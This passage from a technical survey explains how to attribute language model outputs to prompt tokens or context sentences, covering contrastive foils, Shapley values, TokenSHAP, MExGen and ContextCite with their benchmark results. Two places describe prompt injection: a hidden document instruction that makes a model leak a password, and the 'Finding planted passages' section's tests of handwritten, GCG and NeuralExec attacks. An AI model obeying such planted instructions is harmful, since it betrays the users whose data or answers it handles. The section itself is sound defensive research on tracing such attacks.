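For these pairs, Tan and colleagues used AttnLRP to divide the logit difference among the input tokens. In one case, the prompt asked for a travel plan without commas, and the smallest model wrote a comma where "and" would have been correct. The word "commas" in the prompt should have counted against the comma, but it did not in this model, though it clearly did in a larger one. On all four benchmarks, the most common failure pattern was giving too little weight to a relevant word.

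In most of the usable cases outside mathematics, the input scores alone revealed such a pattern. In many of the mathematical cases, no such pattern appeared even after the researchers traced the scores through the layers. For example, one model wrote that $1.0175^{20}$ is about 1.40 instead of 1.41. The logit difference between "0" and "1" depends on a calculation inside the model, and no word in the prompt explains the error.

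Two of the researchers judged by eye whether a pattern explained a failure, so these results partly measure how plausible the explanations seemed. In a removal test, which gives firmer support, masking about two of the highest-scoring tokens was enough, on average, to stop the model from predicting the wrong token.

Contrasting the candidates did not cancel everything they had in common. The beginning-of-text token and other special tokens often received such large scores that Tan and colleagues left them out when scaling the rest.

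### Contrasts between whole answers

Some mistakes have no single wrong token, because they build up over several steps of reasoning. Tan and colleagues suggest contrasting phrases or steps instead. A natural target score would be the log-probability of one answer minus that of another. If the answers begin with the same words, the terms for those words cancel exactly. After the answers diverge, the model conditions each one on its own earlier words, so the two sums are no longer directly comparable.

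Other methods contrast whole answers without dividing a score among the prompt's tokens. *CELL your Model* (Luss, Miehling and Dhurandhar, 2024) explains an answer by finding a slightly altered prompt that leads to a worse or contradictory answer. The user supplies a function that scores how much two answers differ in the respect that matters, and an algorithm searches for such a prompt within a fixed number of queries. The method needs only the model's replies, so it works on commercial models. It shows that the altered words can change the answer, but it does not score the other words in the prompt.

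*Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (2024) applies the idea to reward models, which help train chatbots by scoring answers on how much people are likely to prefer them. The method takes a preferred answer and a rejected one, alters each in turn, and compares the altered version with the other, unaltered answer. Whether the preference reverses suggests whether the altered feature was decisive.

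### Objections to choosing a foil

The explanation depends on the foil, so two analysts can study the same prediction and report different words. For "barking", one may point to "dog" and the other to "stop", and both can be right because they used different foils. A plain explanation of the log-probability also depends on foils, but it combines all of them in proportions set by the model. An analyst could pick the foil that gives the most convenient explanation, so it is safer to choose one before looking at any scores.

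An analyst can't inspect every possible foil, but when a few candidates hold most of the probability, the analyst can examine each of them. With a gradient method, this takes one more backward pass per foil, and grouping foils reduces the work further. Open-ended text may have no natural foil, because hundreds of words could reasonably come next. In that case, the analyst can sometimes use the answer the model gives without its retrieved documents. An absurd foil doesn't help, because contrasting "are" with "banana" brings back all the evidence for a verb that the method was supposed to cancel.

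The most serious limitation of contrastive explanations is that they can hide evidence that supports both candidates. Suppose a hidden instruction in a document makes a model reveal a password, and the analyst asks why the model wrote "7" and not "8" as the first digit. The instruction made both digits more probable by about the same amount, so its score is close to zero, although it caused the leak. It should receive a high score if the foil is the first word of a refusal. When the analyst does not yet know what went wrong, using a non-contrastive explanation as well reduces the risk of missing such a cause.

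## Perturbation and Shapley values for generated text

Unlike gradient and decomposition methods, perturbation methods do not need the model's weights, because they only change the prompt and run the model again. The simplest is leave-one-out, which gives token $i$ this score:

$$\text{LOO}_i = \log p(y \mid x) - \log p(y \mid x_{\setminus i})$$

Here $y$ is the original response and $x_{\setminus i}$ is the prompt without token $i$. A prompt of $n$ tokens takes $n + 1$ runs, and each run gives the log-probability of every token in the response.

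### Words that work together

Leave-one-out gives too little credit to words that carry the same information. If a review calls a film both "dull" and "tedious", and either word is enough for a negative verdict, both score close to zero.

The opposite error occurs when words have an effect only in combination. Suppose the target score is the log-odds of a negative verdict, which is the logarithm of the probability of a negative verdict divided by that of a positive one. The model gives these values for the phrase "not good":

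| Words in the prompt | Log-odds of a negative verdict |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| "not" | 1 |
| "good" | −2 |
| "not good" | 3 |

Leave-one-out gives "not" a score of $3 - (-2) = 5$ and "good" a score of $3 - 1 = 2$. These add up to 7, but the two words together raised the log-odds by only 3. On their own, "not" contributes 1 and "good" contributes −2, which makes −1, so the combination must add another 4. Leave-one-out includes this 4 in both scores.

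### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide a team's earnings among its members. For a prompt, the members are the tokens $N$, and the earnings $v(S)$ are the target score when the prompt contains only the tokens in $S$. The score of token $i$ is:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

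The bracket is the change in the target score when token $i$ joins the tokens in $S$. The fraction is the probability that exactly those tokens come before $i$ when the tokens join in random order. In "not good", each word comes first half the time. "Not" adds 1 when it comes first and 5 when it comes second, so its Shapley value is 3. "Good" adds −2 when it comes first and 2 when it comes second, so its value is 0. The values add up to 3, the effect of the whole phrase, and each includes half of the interaction between the two words.

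Shapley proved that no other rule has all four of these properties. Efficiency is another name for completeness, here with an empty prompt as the baseline. Symmetry gives equal scores to tokens that always have the same effect, so "dull" and "tedious" would get equal credit for the verdict. The null-player property gives zero to a token that never changes the target score in any combination. Exact zeros are rare because almost any change to a prompt shifts a language model's probabilities slightly.

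Additivity, which means that the Shapley values for a sum of target scores are the sums of the Shapley values for each score, is especially useful for generated text. The log-probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so one set of runs gives scores for each response token, for any statement and for the whole response. Monteiro Paes and colleagues used this property to adapt PartitionSHAP, the default method for text in the widely used SHAP library. PartitionSHAP explains each output token separately, so they added its scores across output tokens to explain the whole response.

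These properties hold for any function $v$, so they do not show that a particular $v$ is sensible. Most of the combinations used to compute a Shapley value are prompts with many words missing, so the out-of-distribution objection to deletion tests applies here too. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) state in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* that they know of no well-founded theory of Shapley values for open-ended text.

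Averaging can also hide an effect. "Good" gets a Shapley value of 0 although it raises or lowers the log-odds by 2. A developer deciding whether to delete the word from this prompt needs the leave-one-out score of 2.

Computing exact Shapley values requires the target score for every possible combination of tokens, which takes 1,024 model runs for 10 tokens and over a million for 20. Practical methods therefore sample combinations or limit which tokens can vary together.

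### Keeping the response or writing a new one

Leave-one-out and Shapley values can both use either target described earlier, the log-probability of the original response or the similarity between that response and a new one. The choice of target matters most in explaining generated text because it determines what the scores measure.

After removing a word from the prompt, we can either measure the probability of the original response or generate a new response and compare it with the original. The first method shows why the model gave a high probability to those exact words, and the second shows how much the output changes. Suppose that removing a word lowers the probability of the answer "Paris" from 0.99 to 0.6. The log-probability falls by 0.5, but a model that always picks the most probable token still answers "Paris", so the word scores zero under the second method. Now suppose that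 removing a polite phrase makes the model write "It's Paris" instead of "The answer is Paris". The original wording has become much less probable, but the meaning is the same, so a good measure of similarity would barely change.

Scoring the original response under an altered prompt takes less compute than generating a new one, because the model reads the text once instead of producing it token by token. But the altered prompt may make the original words very improbable, and Monteiro Paes and colleagues point out that an interface that returns only the few most probable tokens would then omit them. Generating new responses works with any model, but the scores then depend on the similarity measure and, if the model samples its tokens, on chance.

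In tests on a small summarisation model, Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that scores based on log-probabilities performed best across three measures of change in the output. They recommend using log-probabilities when they are available. Among the methods that don't need them, BERTScore, which matches the words of two texts by their embeddings, gave the most similar results.

However, when 88 machine learning practitioners chose which explanation better showed how the model had written a summary, 55% to 60% chose the one based on BERTScore and about 35% the one based on log-probabilities. They judged by eye, so this is evidence about the explanations' plausibility.

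### Replacing tokens instead of deleting them

Zhao and Shan (2024), in *ReAGent*, avoid gaps in the prompt by replacing tokens with ones that RoBERTa, an older masked language model, considers likely. Their method explains one output token at a time and starts with random scores. At each step, it replaces a random 30% of the prompt's tokens and records $\Delta p$, the fall in the output token's probability. It then adds an amount $u$ to the scores of the replaced tokens and subtracts it from the scores of the others:

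$$u = \log \frac{1 + \Delta p}{1 - \Delta p}$$

If the replacements lower the probability from 0.8 to 0.2, then $\Delta p$ is 0.6 and $u$ is about 1.39. An important token's score rises on average, because the probability tends to fall most when that token is replaced. To decide when to stop, ReAGent replaces the 70% of tokens with the lowest scores and checks whether the output token is still among the model's three most probable predictions. It runs this search three times and averages the scores.

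Across six models, the searches averaged 108 to 364 steps with plausible replacements, compared with 3,100 to 4,900 with random tokens from the vocabulary. ReAGent still requires a lot of computation, because every step runs the model at least once and every output token needs its own searches. At 250 steps per search, a 100-token response would take at least 75,000 runs.

Zhao and Shan compared ReAGent with seven other methods on GPT and OPT models of up to 6.7 billion parameters. ReAGent came first in 17 of 18 comparisons of results averaged over tasks or over models. The metrics were Soft-NS and Soft-NC, which Huang and Chan later found to favour methods with large scores, so the size of the lead is uncertain. The results also varied with ReAGent's settings. On one model and task, its Soft-NC ranged from 1.5 to 4.0.

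Another of their tests, which does not use these metrics, adds an irrelevant sentence to prompts in which one word largely determines the next, as "Tennessee" does for "Nashville". On a small GPT-2 model, ReAGent's top-ranked tokens included the deciding word in 93% of cases and avoided the irrelevant sentence in 71%. Averaging the model's attention weights did about as well, at 94% and 71%.

*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, described earlier, averages over every token that could fill a gap instead of sampling a few. For this it needs the probability of each candidate $v$ given the words on both sides of position $\mu$, but a model that reads from left to right only predicts what comes next. Bayes' rule provides the missing probability:

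$$p(v \mid P_{-\mu}) \propto p(v \mid P_{<\mu}) \; p(P_{>\mu} \mid P_{<\mu}, v)$$

A candidate is probable if it is likely to follow the words before the gap and if the words after the gap are likely to follow it. The method therefore needs a run for every vocabulary token at every position. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so a 30-token prompt takes about 1.5 million runs. The paper suggests that future work could restrict the sum to the most probable tokens.

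The paper computed its scores for only seven prompts on eight small models. On six of these models, it compared the gradient methods with ReAGent, occlusion (which masks one token at a time) and LIME (which fits a simple surrogate model to the effects of random changes). The result for these three was the same as for the gradient methods, and the test is too small to rank them either.

One of its cases does show a practical use for negative scores. Given a prompt with the labels "Passage" and "Question", Llama-3.2-1B gave a garbled answer about the launch of a space probe. The second half of the word "Passage" had a negative score, meaning the model would have assigned its response a higher probability with other tokens in that position. One of these tokens would have turned the label into something like "Sentence". When the researchers changed the label to "Sentence", the model answered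 coherently.

The paper also notes that repeated runs of the same prompt on a GPU can give slightly different log-probabilities because of rounding. Very small scores from any method that uses log-probabilities may therefore be noise.

### Lengthening the context one token at a time

Context length probing leaves out everything before a certain point in the text. Cífka and Liutkus (2022), in *Black-box language model explanation by context length probing*, start with only the last token before the prediction and extend the context backwards one token at a time. At each length, they measure how much the predicted probabilities differ from those with the full context, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are the same. A token's score is the fall in this divergence when the token joins the context:

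$$\Delta_m = \text{KL}\big(p_{\text{full}} \,\|\, p_{m+1:n}\big) - \text{KL}\big(p_{\text{full}} \,\|\, p_{m:n}\big)$$

Here $p_{m:n}$ is the prediction from tokens $m$ to $n$ only. In one of their examples, a woman screams after an owl flies into a dining room, and the text later describes her as "mortally afraid of birds". If the divergence for the word after "of" were 2.0 when the context starts just after "owl" and 0.7 when it starts at "owl", "owl" would score 1.3.

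A high score means that a token adds information not already contained in the text after it. If "owl" appeared twice, the later mention would tend to get the credit. A Shapley value averages over every order of adding the tokens, whereas context length probing uses a single order, from last to first. Applied to the log-odds in "not good", this order would give "good" −2 and "not" 5. These scores add up to 3 but differ from the Shapley values.

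The method is efficient because one run on a stretch of text gives predictions at every position in it, so $N$ runs cover every token of an $N$-token document at every context length up to a chosen maximum. The shortened contexts also resemble the training data of the models tested, which were trained on chunks of text that could start anywhere in a document. This may be less true of chat models, whose prompts normally start with fixed formatting.

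Cífka and Liutkus analysed eight documents with three models of up to 6.1 billion parameters. Most of the improvement in prediction came from the nearest 8 to 256 tokens, but predictions of proper nouns kept improving with longer contexts. They did not test whether the scores were more faithful than those of other methods.

### Sampling combinations of tokens

*TokenSHAP* (Horovicz and Goldshmidt, 2024) adapts Shapley values to generated responses. The model answers the full prompt, then the prompt with each token removed in turn, and then a random sample of other token combinations. TokenSHAP measures each answer's similarity to the original answer by the words they share, giving more weight to rare words. A token's score is the average similarity over the combinations that include it minus the average over those that leave it out.

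This formula gives every combination the same weight, so with all combinations included it computes the related Banzhaf value rather than the Shapley value. The Banzhaf value does not guarantee completeness. With only the single-token removals, each token's "without" average comes from one answer, so the ranking is the same as for leave-one-out, with the highest scores going to the tokens whose removal changes the answer most. The similarity measure is also crude, since "The drug is safe" and "The drug is not safe" share most of their words but have opposite meanings.

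The user sets the number of extra combinations as a fraction of all possible ones. Horovicz and Goldshmidt found that extra sampling gave more accurate scores than the single-token removals only when this fraction was at least 0.4. A fraction of 0.4 requires about 400 generated answers for a 10-token prompt and about 420,000 for a 20-token prompt. Read literally, the published pseudocode never adds extra combinations, but this is probably a misprint.

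The TokenSHAP paper tested its method by inserting random words into prompts and checking whether they scored lower than the real words. The average gap was 0.033 for TokenSHAP, 0.019 for scores that Llama 3 gave when asked, and 0.017 for random scores. Random scores should show no gap, so much of TokenSHAP's lead may be noise. The comparison did not include leave-one-out.

### From sentences to words

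MExGen, developed by Monteiro Paes and colleagues, reduces the number of runs by starting with large units. It splits the prompt into sentences, scores them, divides the few highest-scoring sentences into phrases or words, and scores the new mixture of units. For a 500-word article with 20 sentences, at ten runs per unit, scoring the sentences would take 200 runs. Splitting the top three sentences into five phrases each would leave 32 units, which would take another 320 runs. Scoring all 500 words directly would take 5,000.

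The framework offers three ways to score the units. Leave-one-out needs one run per unit. L-SHAP limits the Shapley calculation to a unit and two neighbours on each side, and changes at most three units at once. It can account for "not" next to "good" but not for a negation several sentences away. C-LIME changes up to three random units at a time, creating ten times as many perturbed inputs as there are units. It then fits a linear surrogate model to the results, much as ContextCite does for passages.

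Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared these with PartitionSHAP, which could use as many runs as L-SHAP or C-LIME, whichever used more. They removed up to 20% of the tokens in order of rank and measured the average change in the output, where a larger change is better.

| Task and model | C-LIME | L-SHAP | Leave-one-out | PartitionSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM summaries, DistilBart | 14.7 | 14.7 | 14.1 | 10.7 |
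| XSUM summaries, Flan-UL2 | 21.3 | 21.2 | 18.4 | 20.0 |
| CNN/Daily Mail summaries, DistilBart | 13.5 | 14.7 | 13.2 | 9.7 |
| CNN/Daily Mail summaries, Flan-UL2 | 31.7 | 30.8 | 28.3 | 30.7 |
| SQuAD questions, Flan-T5-Large | 61.2 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 59.4 |

With DistilBart and Flan-T5, where the target was the log-probability of the original response, leave-one-out performed nearly as well as methods that need more computation. It did clearly worse with Flan-UL2, where the target was computed from newly generated summaries. This may be because removing one part of the input often leaves a new summary unchanged, while removing several parts together is more informative. The models also differ in other ways that could contribute to the gap.

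Sentence-level attribution may be detailed enough for many purposes. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, used MExGen to explain answers by three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. GPT-5-mini was given each explanation and had to predict the first model's answer to a different question about the same passage. Naming the highest-scoring sentence raised the share of exactly correct predictions by 10 to 17 percentage points, while naming the highest-scoring word changed it by between −1.1 and +0.6 points. Adding the top words to the top sentence did worse than the sentence alone. The test measures how useful an explanation is to a reader, so an accurate word-level score could still do poorly on it.

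### When the model returns only text

If a model samples its answers, two answers to the same prompt will differ by chance. Comparing one answer before a change with one answer after it cannot separate this variation from the effect of the change. Rauba and colleagues therefore compare many answers to each prompt. For each word, they ask a language model for close substitutes, such as "accused" for "defendant", and sample answers to the original prompt and to each altered one. They convert the answers to embeddings and compute the energy distance between the two groups:

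$$E = 2A - B - C$$

Here $A$ is the average distance between an original answer and an altered one, $B$ the average distance between two original answers, and $C$ the average distance between two altered ones. If $A$ is 0.35 and both $B$ and $C$ are 0.20, then $E$ is 0.30. If the substitution had no effect, $A$ would also be about 0.20 and $E$ close to zero. To check whether a distance could arise by chance, a permutation test shuffles the answers between the groups 500 times and counts how often the shuffled groups are at least as far apart as the unshuffled ones.

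Perturbing a 100-word prompt with three substitutes per word takes about 12,000 generated answers at 40 answers per altered prompt, the default in their code. If no word had any effect, testing all 100 words at the usual 5% threshold would still produce about five false positives.

The scores measure how sensitive the output is to wording rather than how much each word contributes to it. Replacing "dyspnea" with "breathlessness" in a patient's notes should leave a good diagnosis unchanged, so the word would score close to zero, even though deleting the symptom might change the diagnosis. In a clinical example, Rauba and colleagues found no significant effect for any of the five highest-scoring words and took this as a sign of stability.

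Rauba and colleagues did not compare their method with others because, they say, it addresses a new task. Across seven models, the rankings of the words in the clinical prompt barely agreed, with correlations between −0.07 and 0.44, and only 0.14 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They attribute this to differences between the models, but noise in the scores would also lower the correlations. Scoring the same model twice with fresh samples would help distinguish the two explanations.

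## Attributing an answer to passages of its context

Many AI assistants retrieve documents and add them to the prompt before answering. A reader who doubts one claim in the response wants to know which passage led to it. In an example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, someone in Boston asks where to see the 2024 solar eclipse. Using a document about the eclipse, the model replies that Boston will see only a partial eclipse but that Maine lies on the path of totality. The useful attribution for the claim about Maine is the sentence in the document that describes the path.

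Sentences are better units for this purpose than tokens because a reader can compare a whole sentence with a claim. But leave-one-out takes one run per sentence, so long documents need many runs. The Wikipedia articles in TyDi QA, one of the datasets Cohen-Wang and colleagues used, have 166 sentences on average and up to 872. Their method, ContextCite, removes many sentences at once, fits a surrogate model to the results, and can work with as few as 32 runs.

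### How ContextCite works

ContextCite starts from a finished response and takes five steps:

1. A standard sentence splitter divides the context into $d$ sources.
2. The program draws $n$ random subsets of the sources, keeping each source with a probability of one half. A list $v$ of ones and zeros records which sources it kept.
3. The model reads each shortened context, the query and the original response, and the program records the probability $p(v)$ that the model gives the response.
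4. The program converts each probability to log-odds, $g(v) = \log \frac{p(v)}{1 - p(v)}$. Cohen-Wang and colleagues call this the logit scale, but the number describes a whole response and is not the raw score of a single token.
5. A regression finds the weights $w$ and constant $b$ that best predict the log-odds from the lists. The weight $w_i$ is the attribution score of source $i$.

The regression method, LASSO, minimises the prediction error plus a penalty on the size of the weights:

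$$\min_{w,\,b}\ \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(g(v_j) - b - w \cdot v_j\big)^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{d} |w_i|$$

Cohen-Wang and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.01 throughout. Suppose the regression gives three sentences the weights 5, 2 and 0, with a constant of −4. The surrogate model then predicts:

| Sentences kept | Log-odds | Probability of the response |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 3 | 0.95 |
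| First and third | 1 | 0.73 |
| Second only | −2 | 0.12 |
| None | −4 | 0.02 |

The second sentence adds 2 to the log-odds whichever other sentences are present. It adds 0.22 to the probability when the first sentence is present but 0.10 when the context is otherwise empty, so no single weight could describe its effect on the probability. A linear model of probabilities could also predict values below 0 or above 1, which is the reason Cohen-Wang and colleagues give for converting probabilities to log-odds.

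The conversion makes little difference for long responses, because their probabilities are so small that $1 - p$ is almost 1 and the log-odds are almost the same as the log-probability. It matters for short answers that the model is sure of. If removing a sentence lowers the probability of "Paris" from 0.9999 to 0.99, the log-probability falls by only 0.01, but the log-odds fall by 4.6. ContextCite can therefore give a high score to a sentence whose removal would hardly change what the model writes.

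### Attributing 98 sentences with 32 runs

In one example, Llama-3-8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica in January using a Wikipedia article of 98 sentences. ContextCite scored all 98 sentences using 32 random subsets of them. Ordinary regression could not choose among the infinitely many combinations of 98 weights that fit 32 results perfectly. LASSO can, because its penalty sets a weight to exactly zero unless the weight improves the predictions enough to offset the penalty.

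This only makes sense if most sentences have no effect on the response. To check, Cohen-Wang and colleagues removed each sentence in turn and counted it as relevant if the probability of a generated statement changed by a factor of at least two. In 95% of cases, at most 11 sentences were relevant to a statement in a news summary, and at most 6 to a statement in an answer to a question from Natural Questions, a dataset of Google searches. The news articles average 32 sentences, and the Natural Questions articles average 103.

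The number of runs can stay small because, according to statistical theory, the number of random subsets needed grows in proportion to $k \log d$, where $k$ is the number of sentences that matter and $d$ is the total number of sentences. Doubling an article from 98 to 196 sentences would raise the requirement by only 15%, whereas doubling the number of relevant sentences would double it. The result applies because the program removes sentences independently and with equal probability, so it can separate their effects.

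Two sentences had the largest weights for the Antarctic answer, 58.1 and 33.9, and the next highest weight was 3.06. The log-odds of the response, plotted for different subsets of the context, formed four clusters, one for each combination of the two sentences being present or absent. Removing both sentences lowered the log-odds by about the sum of their separate effects, so a linear model described the log-odds well.

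One of these sentences also exposes a mistake in the answer. The model wrote that January temperatures at McMurdo Station range from −26°C to −3°C, but the article gives −26°C as the average for August and −3°C as the average for January. A reader who followed the attribution could see what the model had misread.

The random subsets also affect what the scores mean. ContextCite weights every subset equally, while LIME gives more weight to subsets close to the full input, and KernelSHAP chooses its weights so that the scores estimate Shapley values. If ContextCite used every possible subset and no penalty, its scores would be Banzhaf values, the equally weighted averages that TokenSHAP also uses. ContextCite therefore estimates a sentence's effect in contexts missing about half their text, whereas leave-one-out measures its effect in the full context. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that removing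 the sentences their regression identified lowered the response's probability more than removing those KernelSHAP's regression identified, particularly with few runs.

### Attributing one statement in a longer response

A response may combine facts from several documents, so readers often want the sources of a single statement. To attribute one statement, ContextCite uses the probability of that statement's tokens, with the response's preceding text kept fixed, instead of the probability of the whole response. Each run gives the probability of every token in the response, so the same 32 runs can be used for every statement. Only the regression has to be repeated, which takes very little computation.

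Cohen-Wang and colleagues estimate that the 32 runs take 32 times as much computation as generating the response. The runs can be done in parallel, and a user can wait until a claim looks doubtful before starting them.

Keeping the earlier part of the response fixed can hide a source. Suppose a document gives a man's year of birth, and the model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." ContextCite would probably trace the first statement to the document. It might find no source for the second, because the model can work out the age from its own previous sentence even when ContextCite removes the document's sentence.

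### Results against other methods

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. TyDi QA asks questions about whole Wikipedia articles, HotpotQA asks questions that combine facts from several short documents, and CNN DailyMail provides news articles to summarise. They used the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion parameters) and attributed each sentence of a response separately. They left out examples longer than Llama's limit of 8,192 tokens, which is short by today's standards.

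With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, average attention weights, gradient norm and semantic similarity between source and statement. This held for both the top-k log-probability drop, which tests the highest-ranked sources, and the LDS, which tests predictions for random subsets. Scores improved further with 64 to 256 runs. Attention weights came close to ContextCite on Llama but did poorly on Phi-3-mini, so a developer could not rely on them for a new model. In a smaller test on Llama-3-70B, ContextCite again beat the baselines.

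On DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, ContextCite also matched or beat the baselines when the sources were single words, but its LDS was lower than when they were sentences. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that a statement may depend on many words at once, which weakens the assumption behind LASSO, or that words may interact more strongly than sentences do.

### ContextCite as a baseline since 2024

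*AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) later sped up leave-one-out and compared the faster version with ContextCite, measuring how well each method found the sources with unusually high leave-one-out scores for Llama 3.1 70B. AttriBoT matched ContextCite while using orders of magnitude less computation. Using leave-one-out scores as the reference favours AttriBoT, though, because ContextCite is not designed to estimate the effect of removing one sentence from the full context.

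ContextCite has to learn a new surrogate model for every response. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025), by a team that includes two of ContextCite's developers, presents a method that needs less computation. The method learns once how much weight to give each attention head, and it performed about as well as methods that remove text separately for each example.

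*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) gives the most detailed recent figures. It compares four methods on Llama 3 8B and two Qwen3 models, using the three datasets above plus Natural Questions and MS MARCO, a set of Bing queries with web passages. AttriBoT approximates leave-one-out, TracLLM repeatedly splits the context in half and keeps searching the parts that matter most, and TokenShapley compares the model's internal values for response tokens with those for context tokens. The table shows the methods' LDS results averaged over the five datasets.

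| Method | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| AttriBoT | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| TracLLM | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| TokenShapley | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.31 |

ContextCite had the highest LDS in all 15 combinations of model and dataset, but the LDS tends to favour ContextCite because it learns from random removals.

When Trinh and colleagues removed only the highest-ranked source, AttriBoT had the best top-k drop in 12 of the 15 combinations. When they removed the top five, ContextCite was best or tied for best in 11. This fits the methods, since leave-one-out measures the effect of removing one source, while ContextCite learns from removing many at once.

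Some of the Llama results are harder to explain. On TyDi QA, removing ContextCite's top source lowered the log-probability of the response by 64 nats, while removing AttriBoT's lowered it by 39. Exact leave-one-out always finds the source whose removal causes the largest drop, so either AttriBoT's approximations missed that source or the two methods were not scoring the same responses.

Trinh and colleagues also tested whether a method finds the passages a model needs to answer correctly, using 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity with six passages each. They measured how much of the accuracy gained from the full context the model kept when it saw only the top-ranked passages, and how much it lost when those passages were removed. For Qwen3 32B, ContextCite's top passage alone recovered 57% of the gain, but removing it eliminated only 7%. For TracLLM, the figures were 86% and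 25%. On the geometric mean of the two measures, TracLLM was best in seven of nine settings and ContextCite in one. A high LDS evidently does not guarantee that the top-ranked passage makes the answer correct.

### Checking statements and pruning the context

If the sources that led to a statement do not support it, the statement is probably less reliable. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used this idea to have Llama-3-8B check its own answers to 1,000 questions from each of HotpotQA and Natural Questions. They ran ContextCite with 256 subsets and kept the highest-scoring sentences. For HotpotQA, they kept the full text of each short document that contained one of these sentences. They then gave the model only the text they had kept and asked whether it could conclude that the answer was correct. They used the probability of "yes" as a confidence score.

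The confidence scores were judged by AUC, the chance that a correct answer gets a higher score than an incorrect one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The table gives the change compared with showing the model the entire context.

| Sentences selected | HotpotQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +5.0% | – |
| 2 | +3.3% | – |
| 4 | +1.4% | +2.5% |
| 8 | +1.5% | +4.8% |
| 16 | +1.2% | +3.3% |
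| 32 | – | +1.4% |
| 64 | – | +1.2% |
| 128 | – | −0.4% |

Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe these gains as substantial, but the model still judged its own answers poorly, with a best AUC of only about 0.65 on HotpotQA and 0.73 on Natural Questions.

In a second experiment, the model answered each question again with only the selected text as context. The F1 score measured word overlap between its answer and the reference answer. On HotpotQA, F1 rose by 3.1% with the top four sentences but fell by 1.3% with only the top one. On Natural Questions, the largest gain was 1.3%, with the top 32.

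Pruning the context to the sentences behind a wrong answer can help the model correct it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues explain that a model can find the right passage and still misread it because irrelevant text distracts it, and pruning removes that text. If the model relied on the wrong passage, pruning cannot help and may remove the passage that holds the answer. The gains are also small for a procedure that needs 256 extra runs per question. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry found that pruning with their attention-based method also improved answers on HotpotQA across several models.

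### Finding planted passages

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that an assistant later retrieves. For example, Cohen-Wang and colleagues planted a sentence in an article about the Transformers comics that told the model to start its answer with a reference to the transformer architecture. If such an attack succeeds, the planted text caused the response and should receive a high attribution score.

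The tests covered three kinds of attack. The first used handwritten instructions. The second, GCG, searched automatically for a string of characters that would make the model refuse to summarise an article. It worked in only 2% of 1,000 attempts, so few cases were available. The third, NeuralExec, surrounded an instruction with text optimised to make a model follow it.

| Attack | Model | Cases | Planted text ranked first | Planted text in top three |
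|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | Phi-3-mini | 20 | 90% | 100% |
| GCG | Phi-3-mini | 22 | 85% | 85% |
| NeuralExec | Llama-3-8B | 91 | 99% | 100% |

The paper's main text reports that ContextCite ranked the planted text first more than 95% of the time. This is true of the 133 cases combined, but not of either set on Phi-3-mini.

In one miss, the planted sentence told the model to mention 10-ball in an answer about a Japanese pool player known for 9-ball. The rest of the answer still came from the article, so other sentences ranked above the planted one. In another, ContextCite traced a refusal to a sentence about a war protester who set himself on fire. The model also refused without the planted text, so the attribution was probably right, although it counts as a miss in the test.

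These results apply to contexts known to contain an attack. Every context, even a harmless one, has a highest-scoring sentence, so a high rank does not show that an attack took place. The method is more useful for finding the responsible passage after a response has aroused suspicion.

### When a linear model fits badly

A linear surrogate model assumes that each sentence has the same effect whichever other sentences are present. This fails when an answer requires two facts together. Suppose a question asks for the birthplace of a film's director, and one sentence names the director while another gives the birthplace. If the log-odds of the correct answer are 3 with both sentences and −3 otherwise, the best linear model gives each sentence a weight of 3:

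| Sentences present | Actual log-odds | Linear prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 3 | 1.5 |
| Either one | −3 | −1.5 |
| Neither | −3 | −4.5 |

The two sentences correctly get equal scores, but removing either one from the full context would lower the log-odds by 6, twice the drop its score implies. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect a similar problem when many sentences repeat the same fact, because the response then changes only if all of them are missing. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, object more generally that surrogate models have no formal guarantee of accuracy for modern language models.

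Deleting sentences can also change the meaning of the ones that remain. In the passage "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco," "He" refers to Charlie, but without the second sentence it refers to John. If the response says that Charlie visits San Francisco, the second sentence may receive credit for clarifying the pronoun as well as for what it says about Charlie.

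Low scores are ambiguous too. When Llama-3-8B correctly named the political party of the Australian politician Robert Askin, the highest score for any sentence in the article was 0.04. The answer may have come from the model's training, or several sentences may have indicated the party.

Users can check how well the surrogate model fits a particular response by training it on some of the random subsets and computing the LDS on the rest. Adding 8 subsets for this check to the 32 used for training takes 25% more computation. A low LDS means that the scores for that response are unreliable.

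## Reducing the cost of context attribution

The compute needed for attribution depends mainly on how many times the model has to reprocess the context. Suppose a model has answered a question from a context of 10,000 tokens, divided into 100 sentences. Leave-one-out takes 101 forward passes if it removes one sentence at a time and 10,001 if it removes one token at a time. ContextCite takes about 32. Integrated gradients with 50 steps takes 50 forward and 50 backward passes if the target score is the log-probability of the whole response. Scoring each response token separately would multiply that by the number of tokens in the response.

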